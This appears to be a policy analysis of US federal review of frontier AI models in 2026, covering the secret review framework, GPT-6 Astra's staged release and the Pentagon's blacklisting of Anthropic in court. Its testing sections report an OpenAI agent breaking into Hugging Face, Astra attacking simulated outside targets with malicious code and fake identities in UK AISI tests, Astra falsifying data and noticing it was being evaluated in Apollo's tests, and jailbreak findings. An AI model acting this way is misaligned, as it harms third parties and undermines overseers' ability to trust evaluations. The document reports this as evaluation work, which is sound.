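Altman told staff that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The shutdown of Fable 5 made that plausible. If OpenAI had refused, it could still have launched legally, but it would have risked a letter like the one Anthropic received. Withdrawing a model after launch is also more damaging than delaying it, because customers have already started to build on it.

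Waiting did OpenAI little harm compared with refusing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that the first few weeks of such a review add little delay, since a developer needs time for other preparations anyway. OpenAI could also keep developing its next model while it waited. If a review took months, a developer might decide that refusing was worth the risk.

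OpenAI also stood to gain from cooperating, because it was working with the administration on the framework for future reviews and would have had less influence over it if it had defied the White House. Altman told CNBC that developers who want broad access need to be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

By September, complying with government reviews had become routine. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said the review of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

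### What the delay cost and gained

GPT-5.6's general release came thirteen days after its limited release. If OpenAI would have staggered the launch anyway, the government was responsible for only part of that delay. Fable 5 went back on sale eight days before GPT-5.6's general release. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Security teams outside the approved group also had to wait for a tool that OpenAI considered better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

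The effect on competition with China was small. Mowshowitz puts the American lead at about nine months, so thirteen days is roughly 5% of it. Regular two-month reviews would reduce the lead in released models to seven months, which he thinks would still be enough. David Sacks was more worried. He had defended the action against Anthropic, but at the end of June he warned against abandoning Trump's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." His post appears in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

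The main benefit of limiting the release was more time for testing. Four private teams had begun attacking the safeguards on June 3, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before July 9. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on June 26, the teams would have had about three weeks instead of five. The approved organisations also got a head start on repairing their own software, but the public can't judge how much that helped because OpenAI kept their names secret.

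## The unpublished review framework and how it has been used

Officials met the June order's August 1, 2026 deadline for finishing the voluntary review procedure, but the White House did not publish it. On August 3, an official told CBS News that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to release it. Outsiders have had to infer its contents from short official statements, accounts by people close to the discussions, and what developers disclose when they launch a model.

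### What is known and what is secret

The tests and the threshold for covering a model are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), so officials could publish it without declassifying anything.

| Question | Disclosed or reported | Still secret in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models that developers choose to submit | The level of cyber ability that triggers a review |
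| Who tests them? | Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered | Which agencies run the tests, and whether CAISI takes part |
| How long do they have? | Up to 30 days | Whether a repaired or updated model gets a new review |
| What does a bad result lead to? | Nothing specific | Whether officials ask for repairs, a delay or a smaller launch |
| Who has read it? | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft; officials also briefed Meta | The full list of readers |

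On July 29, three days before the deadline, the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary were still open questions, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Even after the announcement, the White House would not say when companies would start using the framework, as reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

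The most important unknown is how officials would respond to bad results. A developer that hasn't read the framework can only go by what officials did before, which ranged from letting OpenAI repair ChatGPT Agent to forcing Fable 5 offline.

A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The source said "China doesn't care about that", so the framework gives officials almost no influence over Chinese developers.

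According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released, which is narrower than some summaries suggest. This protects people who already have the weights, but it doesn't settle whether officials could ask an American developer to delay publishing them, and such a request would help only before release.

Leaving open models out also puts American companies with closed models at a disadvantage to Chinese companies, whose best models are mostly open. The American companies may wait up to 30 days for a review, while Moonshot or Alibaba can publish an open model at any time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The effect is probably modest, since a month is short compared with the American lead.

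Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models and that officials were negotiating over those separately. The administration had considered several other measures:

- an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
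- adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements;
- a warning from the NSA and ONCD against using Chinese models.

### The dispute over secrecy

The government has a good reason to classify the benchmark. Hacking tasks written for the NSA would probably resemble the attacks that worry the agency most, or ones it can carry out itself. A foreign government that read them could learn which American systems the NSA thinks are weak, and perhaps something about the agency's own techniques. If the threshold were published, a developer could also try to avoid review by presenting a version of its model that scored just below it.

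None of this applies to the procedure. A rival government would learn little from how a developer submits a model, who chooses the trusted partners or how a company can dispute a finding. CAISI already makes a similar distinction with its PortBench programming test, keeping the questions private but publishing a description of the test and the scores. Officials may want to keep the procedure private so that they can adjust it for each company as models improve, but the critics object to that freedom.

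More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September, asking it to publish the framework. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the effort. Semafor, which received the letter first, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing the rules.

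A small developer with a model that is unusually good at hacking would have to decide whether to submit it without knowing what security terms the government expects or how many engineers the review would need. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can plan for both, and they had a chance to object to the draft. For now the disadvantage affects few companies, because training a frontier model is so expensive that most small developers are far below the probable threshold. It would affect more of them if models improved and the threshold stayed the same.

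Favouritism is a more serious problem. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor, perhaps a company his family has invested in. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened. It argues that outsiders would have no way to find out, and that an administration already in court with Anthropic has not earned the benefit of the doubt.

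Publishing the framework would only partly solve this. If the document contained clear criteria for choosing partners, a rejected bank could argue that it met them, but it would still need to know which competitors officials had accepted. A useful disclosure would therefore include review outcomes as well as the rules, perhaps after a delay to protect unpatched systems.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, tried to force disclosure with a public-records request and a lawsuit. The government quickly released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, said in mid-September that the case would continue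 and that she expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more documents.

Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed three basic uncertainties: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two articles are not independent assessments.

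### The GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is the best public example of a launch after officials finished the framework. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6. A threshold that did not cover Astra would be hard to justify, but any determination by the NSA may be secret.

The main evidence that the government reviewed Astra is Altman's remark in September that OpenAI "of course" took part. Two of the company's statements about the launch, *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026), don't mention a government review, so they don't show when it started, which agencies took part or whether they asked for changes. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had said publicly that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

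A review of Astra under the new framework could have lasted roughly 30 days at most, because the White House was due to discuss the framework with companies on August 4 and the model launched on September 3. Astra could therefore have been one of the first models to go through the finished procedure. But the 30 days in the June order end when a model is released to other trusted partners, and some customers had Astra before the launch. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a legal software company, Harvey, and a trading firm, Jane Street, on their tests of the model. They may not count as trusted partners, since the order describes partners who help secure critical infrastructure. If they do, the government's exclusive access started before August 4 or lasted less than 30 days.

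OpenAI delayed Astra for its own reasons. After its agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. OpenAI also spent several weeks strengthening Astra's protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. A government review could have run at the same time without delaying the release further.

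The release itself came in stages:

- **September 1:** OpenAI announced the Critical rating and said that it would restrict the most advanced cyber abilities.
- **September 3:** A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme received the model, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, described the first release as limited to businesses.
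- **The following days:** OpenAI planned to give access to paying ChatGPT users and to developers who build on its models.
- **The following weeks:** It planned to loosen the safeguards for vetted security teams through a version called Daybreak Blue.

The last stage matters most for security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the ordinary version completed 2.4% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw can be used in an attack. With Daybreak Blue, the rate rose to 92%. Defenders need such exploits to decide which flaws are urgent, but attackers can adapt them for real attacks.

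OpenAI could therefore sell Astra widely while limiting access to its offensive skills to a smaller group. The most important decision about access is now who qualifies for Daybreak Blue, and the system card describes this as OpenAI's decision. Organisations apply for their teams, while individuals verify their identity and turn on extra account security. OpenAI says it is also restricting access by high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. It does not say whether officials help choose the users, as they did with GPT-5.6's preview customers.

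This is probably a better arrangement than the one in June, when officials held back all of GPT-5.6. Restricting only the dangerous abilities has little effect on most users. But the arrangement depends on the safeguards that separate the two versions, because anyone who breaks them gets the restricted abilities without applying for them.

### What outside testers found in Astra

Four private red teams tried to break Astra's safeguards with more access than a customer would have, including feedback on which safeguard layer had blocked an attack. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which require an attack to unlock prohibited help while leaving the model's skills intact. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company says it put countermeasures in place.

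This looks much better than the result for GPT-5.6, for which UK AISI, the toughest tester at that launch, found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. The improvement may be real, since Astra also resisted far more of OpenAI's standard jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the system card's safeguards section describes no comparable attack on Astra by UK AISI, and it names no US agency.

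UK AISI tested Astra's alignment, meaning whether it stays within its instructions. The institute simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. It wanted to see whether Astra would attack outside targets to finish the exercise, much as OpenAI's agent had attacked Hugging Face.

When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra broke the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects that had nothing to do with the exercise, and invented false identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it broke the limits in only 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated, so no one was harmed.

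After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had built its own test of this behaviour by planting tempting but forbidden targets near very hard tasks, and Astra attacked none of them. The British test used a different setup and found a problem that OpenAI's had missed, which shows why outside evaluators are useful even when a developer tests for the right thing. One weakness of the British test is that Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

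Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had much less time, with only three days of testing. For two of those days, it had high-volume access to a near-final version whose reasoning it could read. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that this awareness and the short testing period made the low rates of bad behaviour weak evidence either way.

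The other outside results covered dangerous skills. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. Irregular's tests confirmed a large rise in cyber ability.

A federal reviewer with the full 30 days would have ten times as long as Apollo had, which is one of the better arguments for the framework. A developer eager to launch has a reason to keep outside testing short, and officials are in a stronger position than a small company to ask for more time. The extra time helps only if agencies have enough staff to use it. In the week of Astra's launch, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models. Fully reviewing all four developers' models in August would have been a heavy load for a centre as small as CAISI.

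### Later releases

On September 22, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. In June, a model rated High had been the subject of a request to hold it back. If the NSA's threshold is close to the level of ability that worried officials then, GPT-6 Sol may also have needed a review, even though it was no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

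Anthropic kept its two-version approach. On September 1 it launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and reserved Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement includes Fable 5.1 in its comparison tables, which confirms that the model existed by then. Anthropic announced the next pair in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

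Under the early-access promise Anthropic made in June, officials should have seen Mythos 5.2 before its launch, unless the two sides agreed that it was too small an advance to qualify. It is unclear how long officials had the model or whether their findings changed the launch.

The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Both developers have testing agreements with CAISI, so some government access is likely. But a testing agreement doesn't show that the NSA judged a model to be covered, or that officials had any say in who received it first.

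### The request to test in Washington before London

ONCD reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before giving them to UK AISI. A September 25 Reuters story, printed in Deccan Chronicle, made the request public. It said the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US systems were secure.

The reasoning resembles the case for trusted partners, with the added worry that each extra group of testers makes a leak of the model or its findings more likely. Still, applying this to Britain is odd, since it is one of America's closest intelligence allies. CAISI and UK AISI had published a joint assessment of a Chinese model only two months earlier.

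If US agencies test a model first, British testers may have less time with it, depending on whether developers extend their schedules. Suppose a company finishes a model six weeks before its planned launch. If both governments can test at once, each could have the full six weeks. If US agencies take the first 30 days, British testers have less than two weeks. The company could postpone the launch, but it would have a commercial incentive not to.

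Less British testing would also be a loss for American users, because UK AISI has repeatedly found problems in OpenAI's models. The one advantage of testing in sequence is that the second team can check whether the company's fixes work. A short overlap would keep much of that benefit without cutting the British period to a few days.

The request did not end British testing. UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra came before the news of the request, so that work is little evidence of the request's effect. But on December 1 the institute also published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had tested both models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. So OpenAI was still giving the institute special access that autumn, although the US agencies may have had the newer model first.

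### The Super Intelligence Force and the president's position

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). A few days earlier, the White House had required federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

Clayton is a surprising choice, because the June order gave the director of national intelligence no role in reviewing models. The director coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but doesn't regulate private companies. A president cannot give a task force powers over developers that no law provides. To stop a release, Clayton would have to persuade an agency with its own authority, such as Commerce's export-control bureau. But the appointment continues the shift from civilian testers to intelligence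 officials that began with the June order. It is unclear how the task force fits with the August framework.

Trump's own statements about AI that autumn were mixed. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). The next day, Marcus contrasted the president's loud opposition to regulation with his administration's secret screening of models. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

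These positions are easier to reconcile if "regulation" means published rules that bind every company. Trump has consistently opposed such rules, while his officials have asked companies to delay launches, share customer lists and submit models for testing. An unpublished, voluntary framework lets the administration make these requests and still say that it does not regulate AI. It also exposes developers to changes in the president's mood, because a framework without a law behind it can change as quickly as his statements did that autumn.

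## Contracts, blacklisting and federal support as leverage

The federal government also buys from the companies whose models it reviews. As a buyer, it can demand terms that no law lets it impose on developers in general, and it can buy from another company if a developer refuses. The Pentagon went further in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a security risk and tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with it.

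### What agencies require of a model

A supplier must meet security requirements before the government can use its models. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's Claude models also needed authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached government users in August 2026 through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT, as Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026).

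Other contract terms concern a model's answers. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency cancels a contract because a model does not meet this requirement, the supplier pays for removing it. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

Agencies also want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to resolve this. The military was already using separate models named Claude Gov. By January 2026 the usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

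On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause bars suppliers from forbidding any legal use.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to accept such a clause since autumn 2025, when the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

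Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a standard of "lawful" use would permit too much.

Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing either limit in its policy, so it might never have learned of a violation. The dispute was mostly about who had the right to decide.

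The Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said Anthropic executives had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, he had good reason to object, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned article that quotes the later appeals ruling at length, cites media reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

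When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

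Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

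Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation forbids

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of the military code and section 4713 of the procurement code, the latter part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both laws let him exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems. The legal publication Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

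The legal effect was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Section 3252 let him bar Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for their other customers. Contractors could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government lawyers also conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity.

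The FASCSA designation covers Claude's use in the Pentagon's information systems, whether by the department or by its contractors. Contractors may go further to be safe. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest they consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures took effect, its revenue from defence-related customers would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

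### Two courts, two answers

Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, exclusive power to hear challenges under FASCSA. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice. On March 9 it filed one case there and another in the federal trial court in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco soon suspended the government's measures while she considered the case. The D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on April 8, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

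| | California trial court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful because of urgency; any error was harmless |
| Free speech | The government retaliated illegally | The government acted over a contract term |
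| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin concluded that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. The risk assessment should have come from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon also could not show that it had seriously considered milder measures.

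The government's explanation had changed as well. In March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a sabotaged future version. Lin thought that this danger applied equally to many other software suppliers and that Anthropic differed from them in its public criticism, so she ruled that the government had punished it for protected speech. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

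The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had a broader statute to interpret. FASCSA covers, among other things, the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave these words neutral meanings, so that "manipulate" meant to arrange or control skilfully. (CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) On this reading, Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. The majority responded to the evidence that Anthropic could not reach installed models by reasoning that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

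The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and cover only deliberate deception. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

The difference in wording is enough to explain why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The wording doesn't explain their disagreement about free speech, because the First Amendment is the same in both courts. They probably disagreed about that partly because they were judging different measures. Lin reviewed a ban covering every agency and a boycott covering unrelated business, which are hard to explain as a dispute over military contract terms. The D.C. Circuit reviewed Claude's removal from one department's systems,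 and Anthropic's refusal of a term the department considered essential could explain that. The majority also deferred more to the Pentagon on national security. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail.

Lin's account of the Pentagon's motives is more convincing, because Michael's email of March 4 makes little sense if he really feared sabotage. But the Pentagon has a legitimate interest in tools it can use for any lawful mission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), objecting that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Anthropic's lawyer replied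 that the government can just not buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The California ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

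### The June 5 memorandum

While both cases were pending, Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

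As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency that still needs such a company can grant a waiver of up to one year, and its head must report the waiver to the White House within 30 days.

The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use", and it is unclear whether Anthropic's two limits would violate it. If preventing use means only switching a system off, Claude may already comply, because Lin found that Anthropic could not access installed models and that the military tested each new version before using it. If a contractual prohibition also counts, the memorandum forbids Anthropic's limits.

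Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, sees the memorandum as an attempt to gain leverage over companies whose technology the government can't replicate. But he thinks it doesn't settle whether the developer, the president, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to hold itself accountable (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The privacy group EPIC is more critical, and says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

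The memorandum set several deadlines:

- **September 3:** an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for AI in national security systems, and a plan for secure computing facilities and an AI test range;
- **October 3:** purchasing rules that bring in the most advanced models quickly from several suppliers, and standard methods for testing them.

The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn these policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Buying from several suppliers would strengthen the government's position, since no single company could insist on its own terms. In the spring of 2026, the government was less able to do without a particular supplier. News reports in the California record indicate that the NSA and NASA began using Claude Mythos Preview in April, weeks after Hegseth had declared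 its developer a security risk.

### How far Washington takes part in development

Outside military contracts, the government mostly helps AI companies build faster, without deciding which models they build. In July 2025 Trump ordered quicker permits for large data centres and their power supplies, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites for them, including the Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A developer that gets electricity sooner can train a larger model sooner.

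The government is more directly involved in the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission and is to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in one platform. It will then use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that can test hypotheses. By December 2025, 24 organisations had agreed to collaborate, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The department chooses the research problems, so it steers the work done on the platform, but Genesis gives it much less influence over the general-purpose models that these companies sell. NSPM-11 also directs the department to work with private partners to apply Genesis to national security.

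Officials can use joint work of this kind as leverage by threatening to end it or by ending it. After Trump's February order, the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to help developers with security by sharing intelligence on threats, helping to vet employees, and working with companies to counter distillation by rivals. Most of this protects what companies have already built. The planned test range could have more influence on future models, because developers who want military contracts would have a reason to train for whatever it measures.

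The government has also bought shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake supports American chipmaking but gives officials little formal control over Intel's products. Owning part of a frontier developer would be more troubling, because the government would be reviewing that company's models alongside those of its competitors.

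Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he did not carry out, came closest to the government directing a developer's work. At first, forcing Anthropic to drop its two limits would have changed only a contract, because the limits were not part of the software. But if Claude had then refused a task or done it badly, the military would have needed Anthropic's engineers to train a different model.

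## What the law allows and what Congress and the states propose

No federal statute requires a developer to show the government a model before selling it or lets an agency block its launch. The June order therefore makes participation voluntary. A compulsory review would need a legal basis in the Constitution or in laws that Congress passed for other purposes.

The Constitution alone gives the president little authority over frontier AI models. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to keep a strike from stopping arms production. No statute allowed the seizure, and the emergency did not give him the power to act without one.

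### Could a president require review without Congress?

While the White House was still weighing its options, Ball and Frazier (May 2026) concluded in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably could not force developers into a review. They looked mainly at the Defense Production Act, the law behind both Biden's reporting rules and Hegseth's threat against Anthropic.

Title I of the Act lets the president make a company accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. This could put the Pentagon first in line for a new model. It might have dealt with one reported worry about Mythos Preview in April, that extra customers would use up computing power the government needed. But giving the Pentagon priority doesn't stop a company from serving everyone else. The president can control general civilian distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential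 to defence, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without serious disruption. Chips may be scarce in this sense, but a finished model isn't, because one more customer doesn't use it up.

Title III offers loan guarantees, grants and similar incentives for producing critical goods. It could pay a developer to cooperate but not compel one.

Title VII is the part of the Defense Production Act that best supports government review of frontier models, because it lets the government demand information from companies and inspect their books, records and property. Ball and Frazier call it a "potpourri" of administrative provisions and say officials normally use it to find weak points in supply chains that matter in wartime. No court ruled on Biden's use of the Act. The government could argue that the military now depends on frontier models, that test results are records, and that a model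 is property. Even if that argument succeeded, officials could obtain information and perhaps inspect the model, but they would not gain the power to delay its release.

Ball and Frazier quickly dismiss two other laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, and it covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In January 2021 Trump used it to order rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. A similar order might cover foreign users of a model, but it would not cover a launch to Americans. Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the Act, and a developer would argue that a model's answers qualify. The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president control over communications facilities in wartime and emergencies, so it is poorly suited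 to routine software testing.

The agencies' ordinary powers don't fill the gap. NIST can write voluntary standards but can't regulate anyone. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that lies about its safeguards, but usually only after it has done so. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. The power to approve every frontier model would almost certainly need that authorisation.

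Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary test of two or three weeks instead, which CAISI would run using published, objective evaluations. If a model looked dangerous to critical infrastructure, CAISI would tell CISA, which could declare that a "significant incident" was imminent and draw on an existing federal fund to help states, companies and local governments protect themselves. They expected developers to agree because no company would want to have skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. The June order also makes testing voluntary, but it puts the NSA in charge and uses a classified test.

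Their conclusion is sound for a review that covers the whole industry, but it was less useful as a guide to what officials could do to a single company. They did not examine export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later.

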